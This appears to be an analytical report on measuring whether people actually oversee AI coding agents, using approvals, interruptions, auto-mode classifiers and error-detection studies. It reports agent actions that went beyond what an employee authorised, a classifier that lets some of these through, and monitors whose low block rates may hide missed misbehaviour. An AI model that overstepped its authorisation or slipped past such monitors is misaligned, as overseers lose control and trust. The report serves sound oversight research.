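Tests could change the human-involvement figure considerably. Suppose 20% of all tool calls were tests. If no test had a human in the loop, the observed 73% would mean 91% involvement among real calls (73/80). If a developer watched every test, involvement among real calls would be 66% (53/80). The 20% is hypothetical, but without an estimate of the real share, we don't know in which direction tests distort the figure.

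### Linking records and adding customers' own logs

Researchers should sometimes be able to rebuild API sessions from the messages themselves. In the invoice example, each request contains the history of the one before, so a program could search for matching histories and put the 42 pairs in order. It would have to search the full traffic, since a random sample would rarely include two neighbouring requests. The method would fail when a customer's program shortens the history, or when hundreds of sessions start from an identical template. Anthropic calls for research across the industry on ways to link requests while preserving privacy.

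A session identifier would be simpler. The customer's program would create a random code at the start of a job and attach it to every request in that job. Anthropic could then count sessions, measure their length and see whether a person returned later. The code would not need to reveal who the person was, and Anthropic could delete it after making these measurements. Linking requests still poses a privacy risk, because a whole session can identify someone even when no single request does. The minimum group sizes for publication would therefore need to apply to accounts and sessions as well as records.

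Three other fields would answer questions that a session identifier leaves open:

- which agent started this one, if any, so that the work of helper agents stays attached to the original job
- whether the newest message came from a person directing the agent, a program, or someone whose text the agent is only processing
- whether the run is a test.

The second field would address the forum posts that Claude mistakes for instructions. But customers would have to fill in the fields honestly, and those who volunteered to might supervise their agents more closely than other customers do.

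OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what a program does as a series of linked events, already provides some of the technology. Each event has an identifier and a reference to the event that caused it. Anthropic mentions its use in Claude Code as a way to let users see what agents are doing. A customer's engineers could use such a record to follow a refund from the complaint, through the agent's tool calls, to the employee who approved it. The model developer would see only the part the customer chose to share.

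Agent identifiers show which agent took an action. A session identifier could link the 40 steps of the invoice repair, and an agent identifier could link that repair to everything else the same agent did. Anthropic cites a 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues that assesses agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring as ways to make agents more visible. An activity log would be useful for studying oversight if it recorded human decisions as well as the agent's actions. For the refund agent, it could record when an employee opened a case, what information they saw, how long they took and whether they changed the amount.

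The customer's own records can also show whether staff have enough time to supervise their agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, studied a company that has records of both its agents and its employees. By August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical employees half their working week. Wilmers and colleagues found that employees responded by building tools to make the agents' work more visible and by monitoring whole pipelines of agents. An API log could show how much text those agents produced, but comparing that with the hours people had to read it would require the employer's records.

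## Approvals, interruptions and questions in coding-agent sessions

Claude Code logs an event when a user approves a command or presses Escape to stop the agent. Researchers can count these events instead of asking a model whether a person seemed to be involved. This removes most of the reliability problems, because two analysts who run the same query on the same logs get the same number. Validity is still a problem, because the events don't record why the user pressed a key.

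### What each event shows

Claude Code has several permission modes, which determine what it can do without asking. In Manual mode, the usual default until August 2026, it asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The user can approve the action, refuse it, or tell Claude Code not to ask again about commands of that kind. Other modes approve file edits automatically or skip nearly every prompt. In plan mode, Claude explores the code and writes a plan, which the user can accept or send back with changes. Claude can also ask multiple-choice questions, which Anthropic says are especially common in plan mode.

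Companies can export these events through OpenTelemetry. For each permission decision, Anthropic lists the tool's name, the time, the outcome and the source of the decision. The source shows whether the decision came from the user, a rule in the settings or a script. The listed fields don't include the time the prompt appeared, so this event alone can't show how long the user took to decide.

| Event | What it shows | What it leaves open |
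|---|---|---|
| Approval of an action | Somebody responded before the action ran | Whether they read or understood it |
| Auto-approve | Claude had permission in advance | Whether anyone was watching |
| Interruption | Somebody was present and wanted Claude to stop | Whether they had seen a mistake |
| Question from Claude | Claude left a decision to the user | Whether the user could judge the options |
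| Approval of a plan | Somebody accepted a description of the work | Whether they checked the actions that followed |

Some oversight leaves no record. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews with developers that found four forms of agent oversight: control in advance, joint planning, real-time monitoring and review afterwards. Control in advance is recorded as a setting, and joint planning is usually recorded as a decision about a plan, but monitoring and later review may leave no record if the user finds nothing wrong.

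### More auto-approval, but also more interruptions

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents used Claude Code sessions to measure how people's habits change with experience.

| Measure | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | Users who signed up after 19 September 2025 | About 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | The same users | 5% at around 10 sessions, about 9% among more experienced users |
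| Median turn length | All interactive use | About 45 seconds, with little change over several months |
| 99.9th percentile of turn length | All interactive use | Under 25 minutes in autumn 2025, over 45 minutes in early January 2026 |
| Human interventions per session | Anthropic's own staff, August to December 2025 | Fell from 5.4 to 3.3 |
| Questions from Claude | 500,000 interactive sessions | More than twice as common on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more common there than interruptions |

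Only one turn in a thousand is longer than the 99.9th percentile of turn length. Anthropic says a typical session has four turns, so about one session in 250 would include such a turn if long turns don't cluster in the same sessions. Anthropic focuses on these turns because they show the most ambitious uses of the product, but they are weak evidence of how most people work.

Turn length is also an imperfect measure of independence. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, and helper agents can shorten a turn by working in parallel. Anthropic doesn't mention permission prompts in its definition of a turn, so a long turn might include time Claude spent waiting for somebody to approve an action.

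The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled. Anthropic argues that better models aren't the only cause, because the figure rose smoothly rather than jumping with each release. It fell somewhat after mid-January, and Anthropic suggests that rapid user growth and a return from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work may have contributed.

### Are experienced users monitoring the agent?

Anthropic attributes the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions to users changing how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to stop Claude partway through. Experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic says the combination indicates "some form of active monitoring".

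The shift to auto-approve probably can't explain the whole increase in interruptions. Suppose the interruption rate depends only on whether a session uses auto-approve, and all sessions have the same number of turns. If auto-approve rises from 20% to 40% of sessions, interruptions would rise from 5% to 9% only if the rate were 21% with auto-approve and 1% without it. A difference that large is possible, but experienced users probably also interrupt more often within the same mode. Anthropic could check this by publishing the interruption rate for each mode.

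Longer turns give people more time to interrupt, so they could produce some of the increase even if users were no more attentive. If the chance of an interruption per minute is constant, making turns 1.8 times as long raises the rate per turn from 5% to 9%. Anthropic's later study of expertise found that a prompt led to about 12 actions in a typical expert session and five in a novice one. Expertise in a task is different from experience with Claude Code, but if experienced users' turns are longer to a similar degree, those users may interrupt less often per action.

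Experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks, which require more human input. Anthropic mentions this possibility, and in its data interruptions are more common on more complex tasks. Comparing new and experienced users on similar tasks would help separate the two explanations.

Default settings affect the auto-approve figures. A new user in Manual mode had to find and change a setting before Claude could work without approval prompts. As Anthropic acknowledges, some of the rise from 20% to 40% may therefore come from people learning to configure the product to suit preferences they had from the start.

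The mix of users also changes as the number of sessions rises. A user who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published the study in mid-February must have averaged about five sessions a day, including weekends. Most users probably never come close to 750 sessions, so the experienced end of the chart represents unusually heavy users, who may have been more willing to use auto-approve from their first week. Anthropic could check this by comparing early and later sessions only for users who reached 750.

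Rapid growth also makes trends harder to interpret. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increased more than fivefold in the first half of the year. So many newcomers can shift an average even if no individual user's habits change, or offset changes in users' habits so that the average stays flat.

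### Why people interrupt and why Claude asks

An interruption is evidence of monitoring only if the user was reacting to what Claude was doing. Anthropic had Claude read 500,000 interruptions in context and group the reasons. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was "slow, hanging, or excessive". In 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% the requirements had changed.

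Interruptions to supply context or corrections are the closest to oversight, although they include both correcting a mistake and supplying a fact the user forgot to mention. Someone who stops a hanging process was paying attention but may not have judged the work. The listed reasons cover only 68% of interruptions, and Anthropic doesn't break them down by user experience. If the proportions were the same at every experience level, users would interrupt to supply context or corrections in about 1.6% of turns at first and 2.9% later. But the increase could also come mostly from experienced users being less patient with a slow agent.

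Classifying users' reasons for interrupting has the same problems as other model-based classification. Claude Code can reliably record an interruption, but Claude has to infer the reason from the surrounding text, which provides very little evidence when the user presses Escape and types nothing.

Claude stops for a similar mix of reasons. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, it stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, and to clarify a vague request in 13%. It asked for credentials or access in 12% and for approval before acting in 11%. A user who types in a password is involved but has nothing to evaluate, and has less influence over the work than one who chooses between two database designs.

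Anthropic considers these questions an important kind of oversight. It suggests that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty, since Claude asks more on complex tasks. Anthropic also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Counting questions doesn't measure how often Claude should have asked but didn't.

The fall in interventions among Anthropic's staff is similarly ambiguous. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, according to Claude's own classification of the sessions. Staff may have intervened less because Claude needed less help, but they may also have watched it less closely. The fall doesn't contradict the rise in interruptions with experience, because interventions were counted per session and interruptions per turn.

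### Experienced Claude.ai users are less directive

Experienced users seem to delegate more than newer users in Claude Code, but less on Claude.ai. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that people who had signed up for Claude.ai at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to refine their work with Claude over several turns, and much less likely to hand over a task in directive mode.

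The results are compatible because collaboration labels and auto-approve settings measure different things. A programmer can turn off every approval prompt and still send ten rounds of corrections, and the session would count as both auto-approve and task iteration. More interruptions in Claude Code and more iteration on Claude.ai may reflect the same habit of correcting the model.

The two studies also define experience differently. The February study uses the number of sessions, and the March report uses time since sign-up. Everyone in the February study's comparison had signed up within the previous five months, so someone with 750 Claude Code sessions in that study would still be a new user by the March report's definition.

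Selection could explain much of the March result. Anthropic notes that early adopters may always have differed from later users, and that people who found Claude unhelpful may have left before they could count as experienced. The experienced group's share of work use was also seven percentage points higher, while newer users asked more often for things like sports scores and haikus, which leave little to refine. Anthropic compared users on similar tasks when it studied their success rates, but for directive use it compared only simple averages.

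If both patterns hold for the same people on similar tasks, the best explanation may be that experienced users delegate the small steps and keep control of the overall result. Anthropic could test this by applying the collaboration labels to Claude Code sessions and comparing each person's early and late sessions.

### Users approve commands but often reject plans

The often-repeated figure that users accept 93% of permission prompts comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Neither post gives the number of prompts or the period behind its figure, so the difference could come from changes in users' behaviour, in the user base or in which actions trigger a prompt.

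The 2026 post also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but many plan rejections are probably requests for a revision, since users reject a plan by choosing to keep planning and telling Claude what to change. A command such as "run the tests" rarely needs revising.

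The difference fits a finding from Anthropic's study of expertise in Claude Code. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged whether Claude or the user made each one. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. People may reject plans more often because plans are where they want to exercise control.

A high approval rate doesn't show that users approve without thinking, since most commands may deserve approval. Many sessions can also include a refusal even when the approval rate is high. If a session has 30 prompts and the user independently refuses each with a probability of 3%, the chance of at least one refusal is 60%. In practice, refusals probably cluster in fewer sessions.

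The approval rate also covers only the actions that produce a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. If people write rules for the commands they always approve, the approval rate for the remaining prompts should fall, even though they are supervising fewer actions. The rate should rise if the people who refuse most often switch to another mode out of frustration.

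Approvals of commands also show little about how carefully people review the finished code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) treats approving actions and reviewing code as separate tasks, because an agent's actions can have effects that never appear in the code. For example, an agent might upload a private file while writing a good function. Researchers know little about whether developers who review code carefully are as careful when approving actions.

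### Evidence from other data and other agents

The closest independent comparison is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Its analysis of oversight uses only the Claude Code sessions.

In Baumann and colleagues' data, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes, which supports Anthropic's finding that most turns are short and a few are very long. Users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Claude asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so people interrupted Claude more often than it asked them questions. Baumann and colleagues note that this clarification rate is much lower than in Anthropic's study.

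Different methods may explain part of this disagreement. Baumann and colleagues' example of a clarification is a call to Claude's multiple-choice question tool. If they counted only these calls, they would have missed questions that Claude wrote as ordinary text at the end of a turn. Anthropic had Claude read the pauses in context, which could have captured both kinds of question.

The users differ too. Everyone in SWE-chat works on public code and chose to install a new logging tool, and about 16% of sessions come from the toolmaker's own code repository. SWE-chat may also lack sessions in which the user abandoned all of the agent's work, and interruptions could be more common in those.

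SWE-chat also found that users pushed back after Claude had finished responding to about 46% of prompts, for example by correcting it or reporting that the code didn't work. The interruption rate doesn't count this pushback. A model identified the pushback, and its judgments matched human labels on 79 of 100 prompts. If it missed 21% of real pushback and wrongly flagged 21% of other messages, the true share would be about 43%. That is still roughly ten times the interruption rate, so most visible correction seems to happen between turns.

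Some interruptions are decisions about plans. In the SWE-chat data, 14.7% of interrupted turns ended just as the agent presented a plan, a step that accounts for only 0.1% of tool calls. Those users were declining a proposal before any code changed, rather than catching a mistake while the agent ran. Adding plan rejections to interruptions could therefore count some decisions twice.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code telemetry from the company's customers and reports a median turn length of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. One minute is the shortest length its formula allows, so the actual median could be 20 or 45 seconds. Some of the longest turns were mostly waiting, including one that spent over three hours on an automated build and test process. The longest turns rose above 150 minutes soon after the release of Claude Opus 4.7, whereas Anthropic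 found a smooth trend. Jellyfish Research can't distinguish an interruption from a user adding context, so its data can't be used to test Anthropic's explanation.

Data from other agents mostly concern permissions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can act freely. The other 720 would have required a person's approval in manual mode, but a second AI agent reviewed them instead and approved 713. After the reviewer rejected the other seven, Codex found a safer alternative for four and stopped to ask the user about three.

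Codex's automatic reviewer approved 99% of the requests it saw, close to the rate for Claude Code's human users, but no person was involved in those approvals. Even in manual mode, a person would have decided on only 7.2% of all actions. An approval log can't be used to measure human involvement unless it records who approved each request.

Studies also define "interruption" differently. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that about 7% of chats with the coding agent Cursor have at least one interruption, meaning that the agent stops to ask the user something. In Anthropic's study, an interruption means that the user stops the agent. Anthropic's 5% to 9% is also a share of turns rather than chats, so the two studies' figures can't be compared.

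### Automatic review changes the meaning of the counts

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except where users or administrators had set another default. In this mode, a classifier reviews actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode is now the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Cursor has also made automatic review the default for new users.

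This change means that figures in the series that began in February are not directly comparable before and after August. A session without prompts used to mean, in most cases, that someone had chosen to remove them, but it may now only mean that a new user left the settings alone. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, so these may become rarer even if tasks and users stay the same.

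To keep the figures comparable, Anthropic would have to report each permission mode separately and record whether the user chose it. It could also withhold the new default from a random group of new users for a few weeks. Comparing their interruptions with everyone else's would show whether people monitor an agent more when they no longer approve each action.

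## Whether a person who is involved actually oversees

A person can work with a model without noticing its mistakes, but news coverage sometimes treats collaboration as oversight. Anthropic classified 52% of Claude.ai conversations from November 2025 as augmentation, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* presented the figure as a sign of close human oversight. The label only shows that a person and the model worked on something together. Neither the label nor the approvals and interruptions that Claude Code records show whether the person would have noticed a mistake. To find that out, researchers need evidence about what happens to errors.

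### Testing a measure against errors

Criterion validity is how well a measure agrees with a separate outcome that researchers accept as the standard. An entrance exam has it if people who score well later do well in the course. For human oversight, the obvious standard is whether people notice the model's errors and correct them.

Suppose researchers plant one serious error in each of 200 sessions, and a classifier labels 100 of them "high involvement" and 100 "low involvement". If users catch 70 errors in the first group and 30 in the second, the label is a useful guide to oversight. If they catch 52 and 48, the label is nearly useless for this purpose, even if every coder agrees on every label.

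Caught errors are an imperfect standard for judging oversight. Someone who fixes ten typos and misses a wrong dosage has a high catch rate but has overseen the work badly, so researchers would need to weight errors by severity. A careful user may also prevent errors by limiting what an agent can do, which leaves fewer to catch.

Construct validity, an idea the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out in 1955, is useful when no single outcome can show whether a measure works. Researchers work out how the measure should behave if it captures the intended property, then check whether it behaves that way. A measure of oversight should be higher for people who understand the work, and should fall when one person has to supervise more agents. It should not rise just because a user writes in a chattier style.

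Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) quotes Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, who says that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks, which makes human oversight more valuable there. Yet in Anthropic's tool-call data, the label for human involvement was less common for complex goals than for simple ones. People may be overseeing agents least on the tasks where oversight is most valuable, or they may review complex work at the end, in another program, where the label can't capture it.

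Another check is to compare the results of different methods. When Anthropic (2025) tested its interview tool on 1,250 professionals, 65% described AI's role in their work as mainly augmentation and 35% as mainly automation. In its most recent usage data at the time, 47% of conversations were augmentation and 49% were automation. The interview figures are shares of people rather than conversations, which could explain some of the difference. Anthropic also suggests that people may refine Claude's output after the chat ends, which would mean the logs understate human involvement, or may think of their use as more collaborative than it is, which would mean the interviews overstate it.

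### Why the approval rate is not enough

Imagine that an agent makes 1,000 requests for permission, of which 20 are bad. The table compares four people who might review them.

| Reviewer | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 98% |
| Careless, approves everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 100% |
| Refuses 2% at random | 0.4 on average | 19.6 on average | 98% |
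| Overcautious | 20 of 20 | 180 of 980 | 80% |

The approval rates of the careful and careless reviewers differ by only two percentage points, and the random reviewer has the same rate as the careful one. The share of bad requests they catch distinguishes them. The share of good requests they refuse matters too, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch all 20 bad ones.

If *b* is the share of requests that are bad, *d* the share of bad requests that the reviewer refuses, and *f* the share of good requests that the reviewer refuses, then

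approval rate = 1 − *bd* − (1 − *b*)*f*.

An approval rate alone can't show how well users oversee an agent, because it depends on how many of the agent's requests are bad, how many of those users catch, and how many good requests they refuse. For example, Anthropic's post on building auto mode gives a 93% approval rate for manual permission prompts. That rate would fit an agent that makes 7% bad requests and users who refuse only those. It would also fit 14% bad requests and users who catch half of them, or 1% bad requests and users who catch none but refuse 7% of the good ones. Similarly, a rising approval rate could mean that the agent has improved or that people have stopped reading the requests.

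The same problem affects automated oversight. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three kinds of public measurement, including how well people and systems oversee agents inside the company. One reason for this measurement, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, is that agents increasingly delegate dozens of tasks to other agents. Park (2026), in the Korean summary *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, reports that in August monitors covered 100% of agents' actions and blocked 0.002%, while people reviewed about 50 cases a week. About 30,000 agents were active at once on the most-used internal platform alone.

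Blocking one action in 50,000 could mean that the agents rarely do anything wrong or that the monitors miss most misbehaviour. According to Park, outside verification would require Anthropic to publish the detection rate for known misbehaviour and let third parties attack the system independently. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

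### Measuring detection with known errors

In a test that Anthropic ran and published, the classifier that approves actions in Claude Code's auto mode let through 17% of 52 real actions by Claude that had gone beyond what an employee had authorised. It also approved 99.6% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but that rate doesn't show how often it misses dangerous ones.

With only 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. The test also includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to detect. Anthropic writes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, but it doesn't report how often people miss dangerous actions, so their miss rate can't be compared with the classifier's.

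A company could plant errors in people's normal work and measure how many they catch. Airport security services do something similar with software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images and records whether the screener reports them. For a coding agent, the company could occasionally replace a harmless command with a harmful one and block it from running if the user clicks "approve". A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate. If a user catches 18 of 20, the interval around the 90% detection rate runs from about 70% to 97%.

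Planting too many errors would distort the result, because people find common problems more easily than rare ones. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A test in which half the commands are dangerous would therefore probably overestimate how well someone supervises an agent whose commands are rarely dangerous. It would be better to plant a few errors over several weeks and pool the results for many reviewers.

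### How often people catch a model's mistakes

Most of the experimental evidence comes from outside agent supervision. Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine, because researchers can choose cases with known diagnoses. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. The advice was wrong for 12 of the mammograms.

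| Radiologists | Correct assessments when the advice was right | Correct assessments when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the advice was right, the three groups performed almost the same. The very experienced radiologists did much better than the other two groups when it was wrong, but they still gave the wrong assessment more than half the time. This supports the view that expertise improves oversight, but it also shows that having an expert involved doesn't guarantee it.

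Training people to use AI may not remove the problem. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. For half the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These physicians had an average diagnostic score of 73%, compared with 85% for the others, whose recommendations had no errors. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 23 points. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it shows the effect of bad advice but not whether the physicians would have done better alone.

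The effort of correcting an error also affects whether people catch it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 participants review an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. Some had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. This requirement made participants less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. If the same holds for agents, an interface that lets users approve an action with one keystroke but requires a written explanation to refuse it would raise the approval rate without any change in the agent. Participants who were sceptical of AI also caught errors more reliably than those who viewed it favourably, and attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did.

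In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Language models trained to criticise code found substantially more of these bugs than the experienced programmers OpenAI paid to review it. This is a reason to give human reviewers automated help, but inserted bugs may be easier for a model to recognise than the mistakes a model makes by itself.

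None of these detection rates can be assumed to hold for people who approve an agent's commands. Participants in an experiment know that their task is to judge the output, and they see errors far more often than most users do, which should help them. But a programmer knows their own project better than a physician knows an invented patient. As in the experiments, similar people who approve commands can perform equally well on correct output and very differently on errors, so a log with no known errors can't be used to tell them apart.

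### Review of agent-written code

Programmers often review code through pull requests, in which someone proposes a change and a project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. An API log may contain every step an agent took to write the change, but the review happens on a site such as GitHub, where researchers can study it because many projects are public.

Hao Li, Haoxiang Zhang and Ahmed Hassan (2025) assembled AIDev, a dataset whose first version contained more than 456,000 pull requests by five coding agents, including Codex, Devin and Claude Code. Agents often worked faster than people and their changes were structurally simpler, but maintainers accepted their pull requests less often. The lower acceptance rate is evidence that maintainers don't approve everything, though it could also mean that the agents' code was worse or that maintainers distrusted it.

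In a smaller study of what happens before a merge, Miku Watanabe and colleagues (2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code across 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 84% of them, about 55% of those without further changes and the rest after revisions. A revision is better evidence of review than a merge, because somebody had to find a reason for it. But an unrevised pull request may have needed no changes, or the maintainer may not have read it. The developer may also have corrected the code before opening the request, in which case GitHub has no record of the most important review.

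Later outcomes can help separate these cases. If reviewers miss many bugs, someone should eventually have to remove or repair the code. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean-language summary, reports that Wilmers and colleagues found no difference between agent-written and human-written code in how often Anthropic engineers later deleted or reverted it. Commits (saved changes to the code) per engineer had grown to about five times their December 2025 level.

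Equal revert rates are reassuring only if engineers are equally good at finding faults in both kinds of code. Somebody has to notice a problem before reverting a change, so less attentive engineers would also revert less. Even if the rate stays the same, a fivefold increase in output means more faulty code in total. To learn whether the rate reflects good code or poor detection, researchers could ask experienced reviewers to check a random sample of old changes for missed bugs.

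### The time available for oversight

A person can't judge work that they have no time to examine. In August 2026, Anthropic's agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked, so employees who did nothing but supervise would have had an average of ten minutes to check each hour of agent work. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports a ratio of 19 to 1 in the company's research organisation, which would have left about three minutes.

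Wilmers and colleagues estimate that non-technical staff would need half their week to read all their agents' output, but the figure varies widely between departments. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the separate figures. The last column of the table shows how much of the output someone could read in 20 hours a week, the average time Anthropic says users spend with Claude Code.

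| Department | Hours needed to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week | Share of output readable in 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% | 100% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% | 77% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% | 47% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% | 5% |

The estimate assumes 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, so 424 hours of reading covers about 6.4 million words. Finding a bug in code requires much slower reading. But nobody needs to read everything an agent writes, because much of it is intermediate steps and drafts that the agent later replaces. A programmer might reasonably skip 50 pages of test results and read the ten lines of code that changed.

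The time available still limits how many errors people can catch by reading. If they read a random share *r* of the output and notice a share *d* of the errors in what they read, they catch *r* × *d* of all errors. An engineer who reads 5% and notices 70% of the errors there catches 3.5% overall. If a tool instead selects the 5% of output that contains 80% of the errors, the same engineer catches 56%. Most of the difference comes from the tool, so a test of the oversight has to include errors in the output that the tool doesn't select.

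Hochstein describes agents that Anthropic employees are already building to sort other agents' requests and review other agents' output. These agents can save people's attention, but a reviewer built on the same model may share the first agent's mistakes. Sorting is also difficult because agents communicate urgency poorly. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger.

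Waiting times show how scarce human attention is. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions at Anthropic was spent waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. A classifier can correctly count a session that waits for a person as strong evidence of human involvement, but the wait doesn't show how carefully the person reviews the work. Someone who returns to a queue of waiting agents has a reason to approve each request without investigating it, because that clears the queue faster.

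Most companies probably produce much less agent output per person than Anthropic, whose employees have unusual access to Claude and describe pressure to use it for everything. Other companies can easily repeat the calculation, since it requires only the number of tokens their agents produce, the hours their staff have for review and a realistic reading speed.

### What companies and users can report

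People who build and use agents can describe review that a model developer's logs don't record. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Melissa Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and did 20 in-depth case studies. They found that 68% of production agents took at most ten steps before needing human intervention, and that 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate their agents.

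Much of this activity would not appear in API traffic. A company's software can stop the agent after ten steps and show the result to an employee, and if the employee accepts it, the model may receive no further message. Evaluation may also happen before the agent has any customers, for example when specialists score its answers to old cases. But the ten-step limit shows only that someone has an opportunity to intervene. Pan and colleagues' figures are also shares of agents or teams, so a company whose agent takes a million actions counts the same as one whose agent takes a hundred.

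Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Such changes affect oversight, but API traffic could look the same whether a company has the clerks who used to write letters review Claude's letters instead, or stops replacing clerks who leave, so that fewer people review more output.

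Researchers would learn more about review by interviewing both the manager who designed the process and the employee who carries it out, because a manager may sincerely describe a check that busy staff skip. The 66 interviews covered 58 companies, so at least 50 companies supplied only one. Researchers could also ask for evidence, such as how many outputs staff rejected last month, how long they had to review each output and which mistake they caught most recently.

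Surveys can reach many people, and a company can link their answers to usage logs without publishing individual data, as Anthropic did for the roughly 9,700 people in its Economic Index Survey. Respondents with a larger share of automated use were more optimistic about their pay and job security, and just as likely as others to say they were learning more. Across the sample, 69% said AI had improved the quality of their work. These are opinions about AI's effects, and people could hold them just as easily without ever checking Claude's output.

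The same design could validate measures of oversight if the questions were changed. Soon after a sampled session, the survey could ask whether the person used the output, how they checked it and what they changed. Volunteers could then review AI-generated work from their own field that contains known errors. Researchers would compare the share of errors each person caught with that person's automation share, autonomy score and answers about checking. If people who say they check carefully catch no more errors than others, self-reports can't reliably replace logs. If automation share doesn't predict how many errors people catch either, researchers shouldn't use either measure as a proxy for oversight.

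Measurement error would weaken these relationships by an amount that can be estimated from the survey's results. Anthropic reports that women's automation share was 7.3 percentage points, or 0.33 standard deviations, lower than men's after adjusting for occupation, so one standard deviation is about 22 points. With 20 sessions per person, random variation in which sessions are sampled adds a standard deviation of up to 11 points, or up to a quarter of the variance. A true correlation of 0.30 between automation share and error detection would then appear as about 0.26. The observed correlation would be weaker for people with fewer sessions, but could still be detected in a sample of thousands.

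The sample would need to be more representative. About 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, and only 12% of the linked sample were women. Volunteers for an error-finding test would probably also be more careful than average. The survey covers Claude.ai, Cowork and Claude Code but not the agents that customers run on the API, and the people who supervise those agents may never have a Claude account.

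### What should rules on oversight require?

Anthropic and critics of human-oversight rules agree that requiring a person to click to approve an action is not enough, but they draw different conclusions. In its February 2026 study of agents, Anthropic argued that requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", as quoted on the wiki page *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*. The company wants rules to focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. The evidence on time supports part of this argument. If an engineer has three minutes for each hour of agent work and spends them approving hundreds of routine commands, there is no time left to examine an important one.

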